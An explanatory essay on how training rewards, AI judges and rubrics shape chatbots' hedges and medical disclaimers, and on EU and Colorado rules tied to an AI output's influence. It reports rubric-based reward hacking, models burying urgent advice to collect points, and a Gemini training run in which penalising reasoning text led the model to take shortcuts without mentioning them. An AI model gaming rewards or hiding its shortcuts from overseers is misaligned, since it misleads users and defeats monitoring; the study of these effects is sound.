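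To find out why, the researchers examined pairs of texts from which raters had chosen the better one. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. They then tested a reward model, a program trained on such choices to predict which texts raters would prefer. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, openly confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

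The reward model seems to penalize hedges much more than the raters disliked them. The type of question may partly explain this, because "I'm not sure, maybe" is a poor answer when someone asks for a capital city. The penalty might be smaller for a difficult diagnosis. The raters may also have rejected some hedged texts for having worse content, since the comparison didn't hold content constant.

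If training removes a hedge, the plain statement that remains can sound certain. In a trivia game similar to the one in *REL-A.I.*, 25 people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, much as they did on openly confident ones. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

Two more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five answers that were confident but wrong, and the other saw five that were hedged but right. In later rounds, when the wording matched the answers' accuracy, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%. Needless hedges did less lasting damage than false confidence, at least in a game where players learned immediately whether they had been right.

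These models are now old. When the prompt didn't encourage it, only about 5% of their answers to exam questions contained any expression of doubt or certainty. The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 hedged about 17% of their answers without being asked, though on different questions.

Developers now often use language models instead of people to grade answers in training, and these AI judges can be biased against hedges too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark to measure this bias. The researchers took 2,000 answers, added a hedge to each without changing its content, and asked five AI judges to mark both versions against a reference answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted right answers written by GPT-4.

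| AI judge | Accepted when plain | Accepted when hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

In EMBER, human judges agreed with the correct verdict on 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. This is compatible with the evidence from Zhou and colleagues' raters, because EMBER's judges only had to check a fact against a reference answer, while the raters chose the text they preferred.

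Some of the added hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", were close to refusals, and a judge might reasonably count them as no answer. Larger models were generally less biased, and judges newer than GPT-4o may be less biased still.

The figures for GPT-4o suggest what training with such a judge would do under a phrasing rule. Hedging a right answer lowered its chance of being accepted by 19 points. Wrong answers were also accepted less often when hedged (11.4% instead of 17.9%), a loss of 6.5 points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected cost of hedging it is

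19 × p + 6.5 × (1 − p) = 6.5 + 12.5 × p

Without a reward for hedging, a hedge loses points on every answer, so training would tend to remove hedges. If a phrasing rule added a 10-point bonus, hedging would raise the score only when *p* was below 28%. The hedges would then be informative, though nobody designed the reward for that. A bonus of more than 19 points would make the model hedge every answer.

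A mild phrasing rule could therefore produce better hedges than a strict one, but a developer couldn't rely on it to do so. When GPT-4o judged answers from Bing's chatbot, hedging lowered scores by 6.6 points on right answers and 5.2 on wrong ones, so a bonus would have this effect only within a very narrow range.

Rewards based on user satisfaction may also discourage caution. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models on ratings from a language model that played the user, in settings adapted from Williams and colleagues' experiments. Responses with cautionary phrases tended to get lower ratings. In the two settings where users sought personal advice, responses that referred the user to a professional also tended to get lower ratings, while those that asked the user questions tended to get higher ones.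 A chatbot trained with this reward might respond to a ban on directives by asking leading questions instead of hedging. But the findings are correlations, and the simulated user's ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model.

### Counts of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers seem to have become rarer in some models. Sharma and colleagues put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

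The yearly averages depend heavily on which models they include. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, which used a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety. The decline within each company's models is better evidence. OpenAI's disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

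Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI answers about medical images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is inconsistent with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which used disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the fall was probably smaller than they report.

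Nobody outside the companies knows whether training caused these declines. Models that diagnosed the images more accurately used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so developers may have thought the disclaimers less necessary. Raters may also have disliked them, as they seem to dislike hedges.

Newer counts still find disclaimers, though at widely varying rates. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models including ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. *But it sounded confident* cites other recent counts of about 70% to 100%. The *Curbside Chatbots* audit found disclaimers in only 11% of mental health answers.

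The measured rate of disclaimers evidently depends heavily on how they are counted. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found them in 11.7% of answers about mammograms from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and in none from the November version. The two studies used different images and questions, and researchers also define disclaimers differently. The decline that Sharma and colleagues measured may well be real for their questions, but it isn't an established trend across medical chatbots.

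Users may not have lost much information when these disclaimers disappeared. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers barely correlated with how often its answers were potentially harmful. *But it sounded confident* also found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's stated willingness to seek a second opinion.

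### Checklists that reward caution

Some newer training methods reward cautionary phrases directly. They grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer to that question. Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the reward can be a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. If one criterion is that the answer should recommend seeing a doctor, a model earns points for including that recommendation.

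Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a model learns from such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical prompts, and a second language model checked which rubric criteria each answer met. Three leading AI models from different companies then compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without.

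With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show where the trained model did worse:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
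| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics were part of the cause. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults. The answers nearly tripled in length and made more incorrect claims.

Disclaimers and advice to see a health professional carried 8.4% of the weight. During training, the share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise in any category. Because the reward is a weighted sum, their contribution to the gain is easy to work out:

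0.084 × 34.9 points ≈ 2.9 points

The total score rose by 13.5 points, so these criteria accounted for more than a fifth of the gain despite carrying about a twelfth of the weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate would meet these criteria, but they did not measure how much of the new text was boilerplate, so this rise doesn't show that the model was adding it. Telling the woman with the swollen calf to see a doctor today because a clot could travel to her lungs would meet the same criterion as a stock line at the end of the answer. The judges' safety ratings fell slightly despite the extra caution, which is some reason to suspect that much of it was empty, but factual errors would also lower those ratings.

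The effect was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with human-written criteria that the researchers had not used in training. The share of caution criteria met rose from 45.4% to 56.2%, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The researchers trained each version of the model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

The choice of checker also affects the result. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the model earned more and more undeserved points. All three stronger judges rejected 39% of its newly earned points early in training and 65% near the end. Some of these mistakes happened because GPT-4o-mini treated implied statements as explicit. A company that used a cheap checker to enforce a phrasing rule might likewise count answers as compliant when a careful reader wouldn't.

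### Important advice buried in long answers

A second rubric study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found a larger loss in medical consultations. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, with a reward that added up the criteria. They then scored its answers on coverage, using detailed criteria for each case, and on appropriateness, using criteria written by practising clinicians. They had kept the clinicians' criteria, such as whether an answer stated an emergency referral clearly, out of training.

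Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

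The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them to see what the reward encouraged. Mentioning a relevant item by name, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop "Go to hospital today" from its answer to the woman with the swollen calf, add the name of a blood test, and still score higher.

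The two rubric studies disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up points across criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. Its researchers grouped the same criteria and gave an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. Appropriateness then reached 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it.

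Addition is therefore part of the problem, but even the researchers' best rubric method reached only 36.8, far below the untrained model. Incomplete rubrics could explain some of the remaining gap.

A phrasing rule risks giving models another way to earn easy points through wording. If a developer added a criterion for offering alternatives or leaving the decision to the doctor, a model could learn to meet it every time, whether or not the alternatives were plausible. The important advice might then end up further down the page.

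Neither study tested how people would react to such answers. A reader might miss a buried instruction to call an ambulance, and the answer would then have lost influence over the most important decision. But Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, so the same reader might put more trust in the parts they did read.

Both studies support the prediction that a model will learn whatever wording earns points. They don't test whether the model would keep its influence on readers while doing so, because neither reward depended on what a reader did (*v* was zero, in terms of the earlier reward model).

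### Rewards for influence and penalties on text

Training that rewards influence can increase it, as it did in the persuasion study by Cheng and You described earlier. In that study, training raised the average shift in the listener's stance by 0.17 points over three rounds of messages, but by only 0.04 points with a single message. If the same is true with people, a rule that checks each answer separately could miss much of a chatbot's influence.

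The listeners were all language models, and the choice of listener mattered more than the training. Even before training, the same small model shifted one of the other listeners by 1.34 points, several times as much as it shifted its training partner after training. The 45 people in the study only assessed whether a listening model's changes of stance looked reasonable, so the small model's effect on people could be larger or smaller than either shift.

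The evidence that training taught the model to express more calibration consists of example conversations. These can't establish that the model hedged more often or that hedging made it more persuasive.

A training run at Google offers an analogy for penalising what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes how the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the working it writes before an answer. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by what it wrote about shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

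A penalty for directive wording could mislead a regulator in the same way if blunt answers disappeared but the model kept steering decisions. But the Google case concerns reasoning text, not advice to users. A model can take a shortcut without writing about it, whereas a chatbot can influence the woman with the swollen calf only through what it tells her. Rules about the wording of advice might therefore change behaviour more than Google's accidental penalty did.

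## Rules and rewards tied to effect instead of phrasing

Effect rules depend on an output's influence instead of its wording. A few laws already come close to this, although these laws rely more on legal judgement than on measurement. Developers could also change what they reward in training so that a hedge becomes a better sign that an answer is wrong.

### A credit score that banks almost always followed

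SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a consumer is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The company told her the score but kept the weighting secret, and said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

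EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a credit score was such a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a score is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding made the score a decision.

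The judges also worried that SCHUFA would escape the rules if the law treated its score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, even though the score largely settled the outcome. After the judgment, such scoring is illegal unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

Giving the bank only a probability, with no recommendation, didn't help SCHUFA. A hedge such as "this person may have trouble repaying" presumably wouldn't have helped either, as long as banks kept refusing loans. But the judgment concerns decisions that one party makes about another. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that advises the woman with the swollen calf about her own choice, and whether it covers software that advises her doctor is uncertain.

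The finding about the banks measures how often their decisions matched the score, which can differ a lot from how often the score changed their decisions. Suppose banks turn down 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If they would have turned down 80 of them anyway because of low incomes and large debts, the score changed 15 decisions. If they would have turned down only 20 anyway, it changed 75. The German court believed that the score normally determined the outcome, but the CJEU describes no comparison with loans that banks decided without a score.

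### The EU AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including systems for certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and emergency calls. Article 6(3) exempts a system from this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's *Article 6*, in the text as it stood in May 2026, limits the exemption to systems intended for one of four tasks:

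- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by type
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- spotting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever task it performs.

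This rule doesn't require anyone to measure an effect, though it appears to be based on one. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider checks its own system against the four tasks, without separately assessing how risky the system is. The provider then documents its reasoning and registers the system. Authorities can fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

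Under the draft guidelines, a task counts as preparation only if the output is general information, such as references to the relevant law. A system that makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the case doesn't qualify, even if the provider requires human involvement. A developer therefore gains nothing by hedging, because "this applicant may not be eligible" evaluates the case just as "this applicant is not eligible" does. A ranking of applicants wouldn't qualify either, whereas the FDA is lenient with ranked lists.

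The same test would cover an output that everyone ignores. In the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, a biased model's recommendations strongly affected whether clinicians called the police, while its flags had roughly no effect. Both kinds of output evaluate a particular emergency call, so both would probably be high-risk. A system that predicts whether a man will turn violent may well count as profiling too. The exemption depends on the system's task, which is harder to disguise than its wording but isn't the same as its influence on decisions.

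A practical reason for this is that providers have to classify a system before they sell it, when nobody has yet used it at work. If an exemption depended on the system's real influence, they would have to guess whether it applied.

The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027 (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The guidelines aren't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The exemption doesn't cover AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

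### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have regulated any system that was "a substantial factor" in a consequential decision, as Krieg DeVault explains. It never took effect, and the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

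Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or health care. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect its outcome. Ranking, scoring and recommending all count as ways to affect the outcome.

Of the three laws, this one comes closest to the definition of influence used here, because an output affects an outcome only if the outcome would otherwise have been different. A hedged recommendation or ranked list that people nearly always follow would be covered if they wouldn't have made the same choice unaided. A hedge would exempt a product only if it reduced the product's influence to almost nothing.

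Deciding what is trivial is difficult. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that the state attorney general's office asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold. The office's interim draft rules of October 6 contain a presumption of material influence. Crenshaw (2026) asks the state to narrow that presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He also objects that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

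Crenshaw, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has a point. A developer can tell from its product's output whether the product names one diagnosis or four, but not whether its influence on a hospital's decisions will be trivial. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day with what Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls "vastly different thresholds", so the same product could be covered in one state and not in the other.

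### How to measure an answer's effect

A randomised experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Suppose a regulator wants to know how much a diagnostic chatbot's hedges change what doctors do. It could run the following test:

1. Collect yes-or-no cases with known answers, and make sure the chatbot is wrong on half of them. Its mistakes would otherwise be too rare to study.
2. Recruit the kind of doctors who will use the product, and let them look things up as they would at work.
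3. Randomly assign each doctor to one of three groups: no AI, the chatbot's direct answers, or the same answers with hedges.
4. Record final decisions, and calculate influence and retained influence separately for right and wrong answers.
5. Weight the results by how often the chatbot is right in ordinary use.
6. Repeat the test after several weeks of real use, because readers may discount hedges once they are used to them.

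Here are some invented results:

| Agreed with the chatbot's answer | No AI | Direct | Hedged | Influence, direct | Influence, hedged | Retained influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 70% | 92% | 88% | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| When it was wrong | 30% | 68% | 60% | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| All cases | 50% | 80% | 74% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The hedge lowers agreement by six points but keeps four fifths of the influence. Whether it helps patients depends on step 5. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time in practice, direct answers produce 19.8 extra right decisions per hundred (0.9 × 22) and 3.8 extra wrong ones (0.1 × 38), a net gain of 16. Hedged answers produce 16.2 extra right decisions and 3.0 extra wrong ones, a net gain of 13.2. Per hundred decisions, the hedge therefore prevents 0.8 wrong ones but also 3.6 right ones.

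If agreement with the hedged answers had risen to 78% by the second test, while the other groups stayed the same, retained influence would be 28/30, or 93%. A regulator who had tested only new users would have overestimated how much the hedge reduces the answers' influence.

### How many people the test needs

The standard formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

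answers per group = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two agreement rates. For 80% and 74%, it gives

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1924) / 0.0036 ≈ 770

If each doctor judged one case, the test would need about 770 doctors in each of the three groups. Giving each doctor several cases reduces that number, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so eight answers from one doctor provide less information than one answer from each of eight doctors. If the correlation between a doctor's answers is a modest 0.1, the number of answers has to rise by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 1,310 per group. At eight cases per doctor, that requires 164 doctors per group, or 492 in all. Kim, Liao and colleagues had about 90 people per group.

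With the figures above, even a test of this size would leave a wide 95% confidence interval for retained influence, from roughly 67% to 93%. Comparing hedged and direct answers only on cases where the answer is wrong would require even more participants.

The obvious objection to these tests is their cost. A test with 492 online workers would cost about $2,500 at the $5 each that Kim, Liao and colleagues paid, but a test with doctors would cost far more. A developer that released a new version every month would also have to decide which changes needed a new test, since most small companies could not afford to test every version.

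The result also depends on who takes part. In the hotline experiment, replacing an unbiased model's recommendations with flags seemed to reduce its influence less among clinicians than among people with no expertise. A developer that tested only one of these groups could be badly misled about the other.

Developers could also game the test itself. If the rule set a limit on retained influence, a developer could pass by making the direct answers more forceful. Suppose stronger wording raised agreement with those answers from 80% to 90%. Retained influence would fall from 80% (24/30) to 60% (24/40), even though the hedged product that doctors use hadn't changed. If the rule limited influence instead, the developer could choose easy cases, on which doctors agree with the chatbot anyway, or make the product less useful.

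The regulator would therefore have to choose the cases and control the direct version. Since an accurate system ought to influence people, the regulator should also judge the product mainly by how much it influences them when it is wrong and by how accurate their final decisions are.

### A reward for stating the true probability

Effect tests check a model after training. A developer can also build the reward so that honest statements of doubt earn the most.

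Suppose a chatbot gives a diagnosis and states a probability *r* that it is right. A simple reward would be *r* if the diagnosis is right and 1 − *r* if it is wrong. This encourages exaggeration. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while stating 100% earns an average of 0.6.

A *quadratic score* avoids this problem:

reward = 1 − (outcome − *r*)²

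The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76, 90% earns 0.67 and 100% earns 0.60. Statisticians call a reward with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

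Under the quadratic score alone, a model could earn the full reward by giving a diagnosis it knew was wrong and stating a probability of 0%. Adding one point for every right answer fixes this. An honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then earns 1 + *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The score stays proper only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated probability, *r*. Suppose the developer also rewards the model when doctors follow its answer, and this adds 0.2 × *r* because doctors follow higher numbers more often. If the model's actual estimate is *p*, it then maximizes its expected reward by stating *p* + 0.1, so it states 70% when its estimate is 60%.

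A phrasing rule can also distort a model's estimate in the other direction. Suppose a rule is lenient with any stated probability below 50%, and the developer adds a bonus of 0.04 for staying under that line. Understating a true chance *p* as *r* lowers the model's score by (*r* − *p*)², which is less than 0.04 when *r* is just under 50% and *p* is between 50% and 70%. The model would therefore report any chance in that range as just under 50%. The woman with the swollen calf would read "49%" instead of "60%", but she would still go to hospital, because she goes at anything above 10%.

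### A reward for saying "I don't know"

A different approach rewards the model for declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call theirs Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ, a penalty that the developer chooses. Answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so it beats abstaining only when

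*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 10, only when it is more than 91% sure.

The researchers first tested whether instructions alone would make models abstain when they were too unsure to answer. They told 11 leading models of the time the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is over 99% sure.

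Training worked much better. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty got about 84% right and 15% wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, leaving about 3% wrong or unusable. It mostly abstained on the hard puzzles. With λ = 20, the model learned to abstain on everything.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model on competition mathematics. Some of the figures below follow from the ones they report:

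| Penalty (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The small penalty was worthwhile because it removed five wrong answers per hundred and only one right one. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers per hundred, but also about 25 right ones. That increase is worthwhile only if a mistake is ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

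The researchers found the same pattern on medical exam questions, including a set that the model hadn't trained on. They also compared their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with one based on work by Damani and colleagues, in which the model states its confidence as a number. The two did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation did better when there was one.

People can follow a hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but this could be a clot" because it still names a diagnosis. An abstention such as "I don't know" gives them no answer to follow, so it should have almost no influence towards a particular diagnosis. A developer who complied with a rule by making the AI abstain would therefore find it hard to steer the decision.

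But abstaining can withhold information the reader needs. A chatbot trained with λ = 10 would answer "I don't know" about a diagnosis it rated 60% likely. The woman, whose threshold is 10%, would go to hospital if told "60%" but might not if told "I don't know". The penalty for a wrong answer sets the confidence required for the model to answer, which can be very different from the confidence a patient needs to act.

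Ideally, one model would adjust its caution to the stakes. The researchers tried this by putting the penalty in the prompt during training, but the model's abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check, and much medical advice can't be checked that way.

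### Choosing words that match the model's accuracy

Most people read words instead of scores, so researchers have also tried to make hedges match how often a model is right. This requires knowing how confident each phrase sounds.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four language models write answers at several levels of confidence and asked online workers to rate how sure 10,000 of them sounded, from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that gives a hedged sentence a confidence score, which let them compare how sure a model sounds with how often it is right.

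Most models did badly. On one set of hard factual questions, the confidence GPT-5 mini's wording conveyed differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the gap to 34 points. On an easier set, the same instruction raised the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one from 54% to 60%, where 50% is no better than random. Tao and colleagues then trained an open-weight model to hedge better, and both measures improved consistently.

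The ratings make readers look more uniform than they are. The researchers collected 50,000 and kept 12,762, discarding those too far from the average for the same level of confidence. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others may have come from people who honestly read a phrase differently. A phrase calibrated for the average reader can therefore badly mislead many others.

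Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to allow for this disagreement by representing each phrase as a spread of possible readings. Their system works on answers that a model has already written:

1. It estimates how confident the answer sounds, or takes the model's confidence from another source.
2. It corrects that figure using questions with known answers. If answers that sound 90% sure are right 60% of the time, it lowers 90% to about 60%.
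3. It looks up hedges that convey the corrected figure with a similar spread of readings.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with those hedges.

The method improved calibration by up to 58% across five model families and three sets of questions. Language models rated how confident each hedge sounded, so the result depends on how closely their ratings match people's.

When a phrasing rule applies, separating the rewriting from the answering makes a training bonus for cautious wording less likely to shape the hedge, because the hedge comes from a measured error rate. A company could still skew the correction in step 2 in its own favor, but an outside auditor could detect this by comparing the hedges with the answers' accuracy.

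Neither study tested whether the improved hedges led people to make better decisions. They may not, since better-matched phrases didn't make people's choices more accurate in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation. Better hedges will probably help most when the reader has another source to check, such as a scan or a colleague.

### Combining phrasing rules with effect tests

Phrasing rules have advantages over rules tied to effect. An inspector can apply one in minutes by reading some outputs. A small company can check whether its product complies before spending money on a launch, and the answer is the same whether the users are interns or professors. For a low-stakes product with few users, a trial with 492 doctors would cost more than any harm it could prevent.

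A sensible regulator could use the form of software's output to decide whether to allow its sale provisionally. Software that gave doctors a list of plausible options and the evidence behind them could then be sold without a trial. The FDA's fourth criterion already requires that evidence.

The next step could be an audit of the hedges, which needs no human participants. The auditor would take a thousand answers to questions with known solutions and check whether the hedged ones were wrong more often than the others. If they weren't, the hedges would not help readers identify the less reliable answers. The audit wouldn't prove that the product has little influence, but it would catch the crudest strategic hedging cheaply.

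The full effect test would then apply only to products with many users or serious consequences. A product would lose its pass if doctors followed its hedged mistakes almost as often as its unhedged ones. Developers would also have less reason to offset a hedge with a long, persuasive explanation, because the product could lose its exemption if the explanation led doctors to follow more wrong answers.

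Even if regulators ran few tests, the threat of one could have some effect on developers, much as the threat of a tax audit affects people who are never audited. This would work only if developers knew roughly what result would count as a failure, so a regulator would have to publish a threshold in advance. Nobody has yet run enough of these experiments with doctors to say what that threshold should be.
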